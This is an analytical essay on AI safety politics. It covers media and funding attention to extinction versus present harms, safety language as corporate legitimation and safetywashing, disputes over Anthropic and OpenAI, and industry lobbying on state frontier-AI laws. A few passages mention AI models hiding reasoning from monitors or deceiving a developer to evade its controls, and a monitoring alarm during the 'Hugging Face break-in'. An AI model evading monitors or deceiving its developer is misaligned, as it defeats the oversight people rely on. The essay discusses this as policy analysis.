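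A mention in a report is only a rough measure of officials' time, and state committees aren't the whole of government. Distraction is more plausible at a summit, where ministers have only a few days. The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 emphasised catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing the summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave other environmental problems to other meetings. The defence works only if the other meetings take place. President Biden's executive order on AI, from the same autumn, did cover bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

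### Press space

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 16,312 news articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks.

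Environmental risks appeared in 1.9% of articles, about a quarter as many as existential risks. The gap was wider in right-leaning outlets, which covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). The gap therefore may not support the critics, because editors who care little about AI's energy use might not have covered it even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the articles and often disagreed with the human coders. The sample included only articles in English that were free to read.

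*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study by the same three researchers, covers six countries. About a fifth of the American articles dealt with AI safety and system failures. Within that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones concentrated on loss of control and extinction. Counting every "safety" article as one about extinction would greatly exaggerate how much extinction competes with present harms for coverage.

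Elite American newspapers don't seem preoccupied with the distant future either. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculation. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that puts extinction ahead of discrimination and environmental harm. It also says that industry leads most coverage of AI, according to several studies. So promotional stories may take more space from critical reporting than stories about extinction do.

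Most of this evidence predates September 2026, when extinction became front-page news. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and Americans were already souring on AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. Researchers could now test the distraction claim much better by counting articles on those older complaints before and after the post. If the number fell while total coverage of AI rose, the critics would have a strong case.

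### Research money

The critics' claim is most plausible when applied to funding, but the evidence there is also thinnest. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on present harms complain that people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit more students and win over funders. Swoboda and colleagues dispute this imbalance, arguing that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive money and that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms have held steady or grown.

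Funding for work on present harms could hold steady or grow even if concern about catastrophe drew money away from it. A field whose budget rises from $10 million to $15 million might otherwise have received $20 million. Whether it lost money depends on where the money for safety came from. A donor who gives to AI safety only because of extinction risk might otherwise have paid for pandemic research, in which case work on bias would have lost nothing. But when a government research council has a fixed budget for "responsible AI", each grant for one kind of work leaves less for the other. Interviews with funders about the applications they turned down could show how common each case is.

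Skilled people are also scarce. A doctoral student who spends four years studying AI deception can't spend them on biased credit scores. The two fields therefore compete for researchers to some extent, though only slightly if most of those students would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable.

### The opposite worry

Bristow and colleagues describe the opposite worry among some people who fear extinction, that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The state reports fit this worry better than the critics' worry, since 11 of the 18 discuss unfair discrimination and none discusses AI with goals of its own. California also passed laws on fake content, while its governor rejected a bill on catastrophe.

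But this evidence also doesn't show that attention to bias led the committees to ignore loss of control. They may have thought it unlikely or the federal government's responsibility, and might have ignored it even if AI had no bias. Newsom attributed his veto to the bill's narrow scope and its burden on California's companies, not to a shortage of time.

Work on present harms could also leave a country unprepared for an intelligence explosion in a subtler way. Most rules about present harms apply when somebody uses AI on the public, for example to screen job applicants. A company that uses a model only to improve its next model might never trigger them. Legislators could pass a dozen such laws and reasonably believe they had dealt with AI, even though none of the laws covered automated AI research.

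Public concern about present harms can also help, if the rules it produces later cover catastrophes too, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope.

Some rules would address both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. Inspectors could use these disclosures to look for stolen or biased material and to check how much of a model's design another AI produced. State committees in Texas and Illinois recommended risk assessments, which in Illinois would continue throughout a system's life. Such assessments would be useful in an intelligence explosion only if they began when a company first used a model internally, not when it put the model on sale.

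The two aims can also conflict over disclosure. Publishing a model's full design would help outsiders study its faults, but it could also help someone copy a dangerous model. Giving the most sensitive details only to a regulator would reduce that danger, but everyone else would then have to rely on the regulator to find the faults.

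## Safety language as a source of legitimacy

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) asked what technology leaders have to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. One possible answer is favourable laws. Another is legitimation, the process by which people come to see an organisation as a rightful holder of its power. A company that sounds responsible may find it easier to hire researchers and get ministers to listen, even if no law changes.

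### Why people accept an organisation's power

The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard account of legitimacy in a 1995 article. An organisation has it when people generally assume that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms they share. They can assume this for different reasons:

| Form of legitimacy | Why people accept the organisation | AI example |
|---|---|---|
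| Pragmatic | It serves their interests | A bank buys a company's model because a careful developer seems less likely to leak the bank's data |
| Moral | They think it does the right thing | Anthropic had a seat at the table when the Pope presented an encyclical on AI |
| Cognitive | They take it for granted, or can't picture an alternative | Ministers planning a safety summit invite the heads of the leading labs without discussing whether they should |

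One form of legitimacy can lead to another. In On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant discusses how Anthropic positioned itself as the "ethical AI company" and how that image seemed to be helping it reach a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The image may well have helped, but strong models and rising sales also attract investors, so the valuation can't show how much the image contributed.

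Cognitive legitimacy is the hardest to notice. Someone who takes it for granted that a few companies will build superintelligence may have firm opinions about how they should do it without ever asking whether they should. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that politicians pay attention to a possible future only if it seems plausible, so whoever makes a future seem plausible has some power over policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many made bold claims with little support, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they note that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. Their criticism therefore applies to the academic literature and doesn't settle how strong the case for danger is.

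Legitimation differs from regulatory capture because it doesn't require any change in policy. It also differs from lying. A company might publish an 80-page safety plan and its chief executive might believe every word. If the plan leads a pension fund to invest and two gifted researchers to join the company instead of a university, the company has become more powerful without deceiving anyone or influencing a law.

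Gaining legitimacy is not always bad. People rightly trust a good hospital because it treats patients well. A company's reputation for safety is likewise deserved if it is based on the company's actions and not only on its statements.

### Announced policies and daily work

An organisation's conduct can stop matching its reputation without anyone planning it. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how this happens. Organisations set up the departments and procedures that people expect because these make them look well run. When the procedures get in the way of the work, an organisation often keeps them on paper and works as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids close inspection, which would show that the procedures aren't being followed.

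An AI company could decouple its safety policy from its releases in a similar way. Its policy team might write that no model will go on sale until testers have finished, while its product team gives the testers until Monday because a rival will launch on Tuesday. The policy team may be sincere, and the testers may sign the form even if they needed more time.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some evidence that this happens. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon thought both OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. He saw the work from inside, which few critics have. But this is one person's judgement of two companies' priorities, and it doesn't identify a policy that either of them ignored. There is more specific evidence from OpenAI, which continued a test after its monitoring tool had raised an alarm, before the Hugging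 Face break-in. But one bad decision could be an ordinary mistake. Showing decoupling would require evidence of a pattern, such as a record of how often alarms had stopped a test.

### Deciding what counts as safe

A company gains a great deal if it can choose the meaning of "safe". Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried about this soon after the Bletchley Park summit, when governments and technology executives had suddenly taken up the word. Deepak gives the example of an AI system that rejects a woman's job application for reasons tied to her sex. The software hasn't crashed or been hacked, and unless it explains its decision, she may never find out that it discriminated against her, so she can't complain. The system would count as safe if the word meant only that nothing goes visibly wrong.

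Deepak P. feared that such a definition would give harmful AI a "veneer of safety", and thought the word had already affected the EU's AI Act. The 2021 draft used "safety" mostly for the safety of people, whereas the European Parliament promised in a December 2023 press release that AI itself would be safe. This is weak evidence, since press releases are simplified and the first article of the final law still refers to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Deepak also complained that safety advocates hardly mentioned transparency, but transparency about safety testing has since become the main requirement of several state laws. Those laws would not help the rejected applicant, who needs an explanation of one decision.

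Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, measured how OpenAI uses the language of safety and ethics. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They used software to count words belonging to 75 concepts and to group phrases with similar meanings. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how each one used the word.

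| Word on OpenAI's website | Uses in 2019 | Uses in 2022 | Uses in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 40 |
| Ethics, ethical | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles mentioned ethics, and 11 of those did so once. The article that used the word most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used any form of the word "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in research papers, where 31 out of 180 used it. Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

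These are raw counts, so some of the growth since 2019 may only be because OpenAI published more. Publishing more can't explain why "safety" appeared about 98 times as often as "ethics" in the same year. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" peaked in 2017, for example, because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

Wilfley and colleagues report finding "significant ethics washing". Their word counts don't support that, because a company can't gain much of a reputation for ethics by using the word so rarely. The counts do show that OpenAI describes responsible behaviour in terms of safety and risk. Those words suit questions that engineers can test, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, better than questions about who should profit from AI. But OpenAI could also discuss fairness or workers' rights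 without using the word "ethics", and someone would have to read the articles to find out how often it did.

### Danger as proof of power

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. For example, a company tells advertisers that it can predict what people will buy, and a critic then writes that the company can control people's minds. The critic's claim is alarming, but it also flatters the company, and neither of them checks how well the advertisements work. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists.

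Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, apply a similar idea to executives and protesters. They point out that "AI" is a vague term that can mean a chatbot, a climate model or a machine that doesn't exist yet. Like Gebru and her co-authors, they think that talking about all of these as one thing with a will of its own hides the people who build them. Talking this way also makes AI seem powerful, so an executive's warning can serve as advertising, and protesters who attack "AI" in general reinforce the same impression.

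Luccioni and LaCroix also think alarm and hype work together. The prospect of catastrophe justifies investing more in safer systems, and the promised benefits justify giving the companies the authority and resources to build them. Decisions about electricity, land and jobs then look like engineering problems, which gives the industry's experts more say than voters.

This is a good account of how a warning could make people defer to the person who gives it. Someone who believes that only a handful of engineers understand a deadly machine will probably want those engineers involved in decisions about it. The account is less convincing as a judgement on the warnings themselves. Luccioni and LaCroix call the fear of AI a moral panic, which they define as outrage far greater than the objective harm. Whether the fear is excessive depends on how dangerous AI is, and analysing the word "AI" can't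 establish that.

Their own examples also suggest that alarm has not made the public more accepting of AI. By late 2026, polls found that most Americans opposed building more data centres, and New York State and Thailand had temporarily halted construction. Students booed graduation speakers who mentioned AI. Much of this anger was about electricity, water and work, so warnings of catastrophe may not have caused it. But if the warnings were meant to win public acceptance, they were not working very well. They might have worked better on investors, who can find a company frightening and still expect it to make money.

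A useful way to separate a warning from criti-hype is to ask whether anyone could check it. A company that says "Our next model may be too powerful for humanity" tells listeners little except that the model is impressive. If the company says "In our tests, the model hid its reasoning from a monitor in 30 of 100 trials," another laboratory can look for the same fault, and the admission might embarrass the company.

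### When safety techniques weaken oversight

Companies can also gain legitimacy from technical work. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine techniques that companies present as protecting the public and ask what else the techniques do. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between methods that help a company avoid existing law and methods that help it obtain a more convenient law in future. Wu drew this distinction in 2003, when file-sharing networks were making copyright law hard to enforce.

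| Technique | How it could weaken oversight | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The company can argue that encrypted records aren't personal data | In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted records, to learn whether people who saw an online advert later bought something in a shop |
| Federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices | The company never holds the data, so it has none to show an inspector | Google told the EU in 2021 that such methods would make it hard to meet the draft AI Act's rules on datasets |
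| Synthetic data, which a computer generates | Rules on consent and copyright may not apply | Up to 14% of the training data for Adobe's Firefly, which Adobe promotes as respecting copyright, may have come from another company's AI |
| Open-source release | It can earn an exemption | Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts it except for certain uses |
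| Safety evaluations | Voluntary testing can seem good enough to make a law unnecessary | Amodei wrote in 2024 that the young science of evaluation was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" |
| Constitutional AI, in which AI helps train a model to follow written principles | Human supervision can seem unnecessary | The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that the method "ensures" that the AI follows its rules |

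Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail. Encryption protects messages, and federated learning can let hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' records. But a technique that protects data from thieves can also hide it from regulators.

The cases differ in how much they prove. Google asked for an open-source exemption and got one, although others wanted it too. It also asked the EU to give privacy techniques priority over the rules on datasets, but the final law contains no explicit exemption for them. In the archive unit's case, officials seem to have overestimated a technique, which could have happened even if the company described it accurately.

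Safety evaluations are the case most directly relevant to an intelligence explosion. According to Yew and Judge, companies say their tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but that the science behind them is too young to support a law. The companies call for more research, which makes the tests look more scientific and the voluntary promises look more adequate. Governments can contribute to this cycle when they set up institutes to improve the tests instead of requiring companies to pass them.

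The companies' position is consistent, because a company can replace a bad test in a week, while a legislature may need years to amend a law that requires it. The position becomes an excuse only if the science never matures enough to put tests into law. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* raised that problem when Amodei still wanted lawmakers to start with transparency laws. He also thought that powerful AI was a year or two away, which left little time for stronger laws to follow. He has since asked for mandatory tests, so he did not put them off indefinitely. The White House Accord shows that governments may still accept promises where they could have made rules.

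Voluntary measures can also win approval without changing much. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". Claude may already have been safe enough to need no changes. But customers could approve of the policy without giving up anything, and they could not yet know whether Anthropic would keep to it when doing so became expensive.

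### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Ethics washing means using ethical commitments to improve an organisation's reputation without letting them limit what it does. Evidence of it would come from the organisation's decisions, because a long page of principles doesn't show whether the principles limit anything. For example, an ethics board that reviewed 200 products, objected to 30 and stopped none would look like ethics washing, unless the company had fixed the 30 before selling them.

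Safetywashing is the same practice applied to safety. In 2024 researchers led by Richard Ren used the word more narrowly, to mean presenting an AI system's general progress as progress in safety. Suppose a company trains a model with a new safety method and its score on a truthfulness test rises from 70 to 85. If an equally capable model without the method scores 84, the method accounts for only one point. The company has made a better model and can honestly report the score, but it has learned almost nothing about how to make AI safe.

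This narrower kind is easier to detect because outsiders with access to both models can run the comparison. Detecting the broader kind usually requires internal records or a public conflict between safety and profit.

### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* was published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

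The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported about 430 signatures by the next evening, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories include people who want to halt AI development, such as the founder of PauseAI, and people who want to speed it up, such as Guillaume Verdon. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow also signed.

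The statement's signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They are therefore disputing whether Anthropic deserves its reputation for safety. Someone could agree with them and still think that Anthropic is the most careful of the leading developers and that its leaders are honest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

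In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. They also allege that it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In the statement itself, signatories object to "self-serving regulation", a phrase vague enough to suit both those who want stricter rules and those who suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt its competitors.

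The charge that Anthropic weakened its pause commitments is the most damaging because anyone can compare the two versions of the policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, and that its policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms from today's chatbots. But Anthropic would have had little reason to drop the commitments if they had been only a veneer, so removing them suggests that they restricted the company or that it expected them to. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is also doubtful, since Khlaaf was commenting on news coverage of the change.

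Nate Soares, who signed the statement, summarises the defence of racing in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). AI company leaders say that they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. If that is true, a pause by Anthropic alone would mainly help less careful companies. Anthropic could then consistently drop a promise to pause alone and call for everyone to slow down together, as Amodei did that September.

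Soares isn't sure that racing is always wrong in this situation. But he argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the situation, and that Amodei hasn't. When Amodei was asked on television in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, he turned to Coxon's resignation and said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon quickly disavowed this. Still, one evasive answer is minor compared with Amodei's several long essays about the danger.

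Another weakness of the defence is that any leading company can use it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each race because they consider themselves safer than the other two, at least two are wrong, and all three go as fast as they can. Outsiders therefore need evidence of who is safer beyond a company's own account of its values.

Judging by the signatures, Anthropic lost some moral legitimacy among people who know the subject well. Ten days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was losing allies that had helped make it. Nolan also described it as a $1 trillion public company, so investors had evidently not abandoned it.

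### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

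Both sides could be describing the same events accurately. A company with secrets worth billions of dollars needs rules about who may share them, and safety researchers have to follow those rules too. But if the rules make it risky to tell an evaluator about a problem, the evaluator may see only what the company wants to show. That would be the kind of decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, because the company would officially support outside evaluation but limit inspection in practice.

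To decide between the two accounts, it would help to know what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed Korbak to share, and how OpenAI had treated people outside the safety teams who handled information in the same way. OpenAI's account would be more believable if it had fired them too, and the researchers' account would be more believable if it had only reprimanded them. OpenAI holds most of the relevant records, so the public has to rely on the word of people with a stake in the answer.

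The dismissals could affect safety whichever account is right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. An employee who has noticed a fault in a model doesn't know the details of the investigation, only that three colleagues talked to outsiders and lost their jobs. OpenAI could make staff less afraid to speak by stating exactly what they may tell evaluators. In November it announced agreements that let four outside assessors, including METR, publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

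### Promises that outsiders can enforce

Safety language can also restrict the companies that use it, because a public promise gives outsiders a standard to judge them by. Critics could accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges only because it had made some. Even an insincere promise can be useful if somebody can make the company keep it.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who could act? | Result |
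|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook told users they could keep information private | Yes, after investigation | The US Federal Trade Commission, under a law against deceiving consumers | A settlement in 2011 and a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order |
| OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence in 2023 | Only through insiders | Nobody outside | The team broke up in 2024, and insiders told the press that it had never received its share |
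| Anthropic committed itself to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Partly | Nobody outside | Anthropic removed the commitment in 2026 |

Facebook's promise was enforceable because an agency had the power to investigate and a law to apply. The penalty still came eight years after the settlement. AI companies could release many generations of models in that time, so the same process would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's pledge was precise enough for insiders to notice a shortfall, but they could only complain, and Anthropic could change its promise before it had to keep it.

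Selling shares to the public may make some of Anthropic's safety claims easier to enforce. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value, so a false claim about safety testing could become expensive. But American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts, which gives companies a reason to say "we take safety seriously" instead of "we test every model for six weeks". The law also protects shareholders from losing money, so they would have little basis to sue over a reckless decision that made them richer.

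Public criticism can also lead companies to promise less about safety if broken pledges cause scandals and silence doesn't. A developer that never promised to pause can't break that promise, so campaigns against hypocrisy fall hardest on companies that have made pledges. California's SB 53 removes some of the advantage of staying silent by requiring all large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, whether or not they want a reputation for safety.

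## What AI companies have lobbied for, and who accuses whom of capture

AI companies helped shape SB 53 and the other state laws that now apply to them. Their letters to legislators, their testimony and their leaders' donations are better evidence of what they want than speeches about the future of humanity, because a company writing about a bill has to take a position on particular rules.

Companies attempting entry-barrier capture can be expected to back binding rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Those attempting corrosive capture should prefer voluntary promises, ask for weaker bills and support preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies sincerely worried about safety should support at least some rules that would cost them money or delay their own products.

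Many positions fit more than one of these explanations. A large company that endorses a law requiring what it already does may be sincere, may want its rivals to bear the same costs, or may hope to prevent a stricter law. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a bill that is sure to pass. Companies reveal more about their motives when they comment while legislators can still change the text, and when they comment on clauses that would restrict them.

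### What the laws require

Fortune (2024) lists the duties in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three state laws that followed. The table lists New York's RAISE Act twice because it changed so much after the legislature passed it.

| Measure | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
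|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Those using over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train a model | Safety protocol, ability to shut a model down, incident reports, liability for some harms | Depended on training cost |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Those using over 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million |
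| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Those spending over $100 million on computing for training | Detailed safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of models posing an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |
| New York RAISE Act, final version (2026) | As in SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
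| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and yearly outside audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve an AI helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

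SB 53 also requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is useful for tracking automated AI research, though the public can't see the summaries.

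SB 53's reporting rule is narrower than it sounds. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would probably count as a "critical safety incident" only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fines are also small for the largest companies, since $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

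### Who supported what

| Measure | Support | Opposition or requests for weaker rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI joined its voluntary code of practice | OpenAI didn't want its GPT models classed as high-risk; Google wanted an open-source exemption |
| SB 1047 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, IBM, Google (unless amended), Meta ("concerns"), Marc Andreessen |
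| SB 53 | Anthropic | AI developers sought and won changes |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Some start-ups and investors | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, American Innovators Network |
| RAISE Act, as signed | OpenAI and Anthropic | Leading the Future later spent millions against its co-author |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association |
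| Federal preemption | Leading the Future; OpenAI has asked for federal rules in place of state ones | Members of both parties in Congress; Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state laws |

OpenAI lobbied against a "high-risk" label in Europe around the time Altman was asking the US Senate for a licensing agency. A company can consistently want licences for future models and light rules for current ones, but anyone who had listened only to the Senate hearing would have expected OpenAI to ask Europe for more regulation.

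### SB 1047 split the companies

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced models. No such federal law existed, so blocking the state bill would leave OpenAI with voluntary commitments.

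Anthropic supported the bill only after the legislature had adopted many of the company's amendments. Critics accuse Anthropic more often than any other company of wanting strict rules, but here it helped weaken the bill. Among other changes, it had asked the legislature to narrow the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. This could be corrosive capture if that power would have prevented a disaster, or useful expertise if it would have produced only paperwork.

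Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no big technology company had publicly backed SB 1047. Every major AI company, including Anthropic, either was lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was, although members don't always agree with their trade group. Google predicted in a letter that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters.

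Most of the incumbents did not support SB 1047, which suggests that it was not their scheme to keep out competitors. Musk, who did support it, is a possible exception. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggests that his motives may have been mixed, since he had called for a six-month pause while continuing to develop his own AI. But xAI was still trying to catch up, and the bill would have applied to its large models too.

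Start-ups also opposed the bill. More than 130 founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model, but many build products on models that Meta gives away. Meta complained that developers could be liable for how other people used their technology, Government Technology reports. If Meta had responded by ending its free releases, even start-ups that the bill exempted would have been hurt. This is the best version of the argument that safety rules hurt small firms, and it doesn't assume that anyone intended the harm.

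### How New York's bill changed

The RAISE Act offers better evidence about influence because anyone can compare the bill the legislature passed with the law that took effect. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave leading AI companies an early draft. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that some sent detailed comments. Bores said others, particularly venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest edits and then spent money trying to defeat the bill.

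One opponent of the RAISE Act was the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2025 it signed New York lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other bills. Its Google advertisements about the act appeared more than six million times. In some Facebook advertisements, it told voters that the act was bad for start-ups, although the act applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train models.

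Larger companies lobbied too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like this one.

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and stronger wording on safety plans, but they lost the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that California had changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers. Companies could therefore influence New York's law through a text they had already helped to soften in California.

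This looks a lot like corrosive capture. Industry groups set out to stop or weaken a bill, and the bill became weaker. But Hochul also had an ordinary reason to copy California, which was to avoid giving companies two sets of rules. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) praised the final law for that. President Trump was also preparing an order against state AI laws, and Hochul signed the act eight days after he issued it (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). Records of what the lobbyists asked Hochul for would help show how much the lobbying affected the law.

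One of the changes contradicts the entry-barrier theory. The original bill covered any developer that spent enough on computing, while the final law applies its main duties only to those with over $500 million in revenue. That helps well-funded new companies with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

It also leaves a gap that would matter in an intelligence explosion. A company could raise billions of dollars, use its best model only to develop the next one, and sell nothing. Under SB 53, whose threshold New York copied, such a company would have to report critical safety incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework. The act's fines apply only to large developers, so the company couldn't be fined for failing to report them.

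### Audits in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for Illinois's SB 315, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The trade association NetChoice (2026) testified against it and called the audit requirement "critically flawed", partly because auditors would have to interpret vague terms such as "meaningful human oversight".

The two companies' support fits all three explanations to some extent. Audits give outsiders a way to check a company's claims, which a company worried about safety should want. They also impose costs on rivals. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said the law would set a baseline "that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". But smaller developers are exempt, so the rivals who would pay are mostly other large companies. The auditors check whether a company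 follows its own framework, so a company can expect an easier audit if it writes a less demanding one.

OpenAI's record in Illinois is inconsistent. It had earlier supported a different bill that would have limited AI companies' liability for mass harm. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, later said that the blanket support for that bill was an oversight and that OpenAI had never supported the liability shield. A company that wanted weak rules would have supported the earlier bill, and standing by that support would have hurt the company's reputation.

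An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but that requirement was removed. New York dropped a similar provision after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Illinois kept the requirement, and two leading developers publicly supported its bill. Three states are too few to prove that their support made the difference, but the pattern suggests that companies' positions on individual clauses matter more than their general enthusiasm for regulation.

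### Preemption

Nearly everyone in this debate, including Bores and Gounardes, says a good federal law would be better than many state laws, but they disagree about what should happen until Congress passes one. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025, opposition from members of both parties twice defeated attempts in Congress to limit those laws.

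Whether preemption weakens regulation depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress replaced state rules on safety testing with a federal test that every leading developer had to pass, companies would have one set of rules to follow, and the public might be safer. If Congress cancelled the state rules without replacing them, companies would have no such rules to follow.

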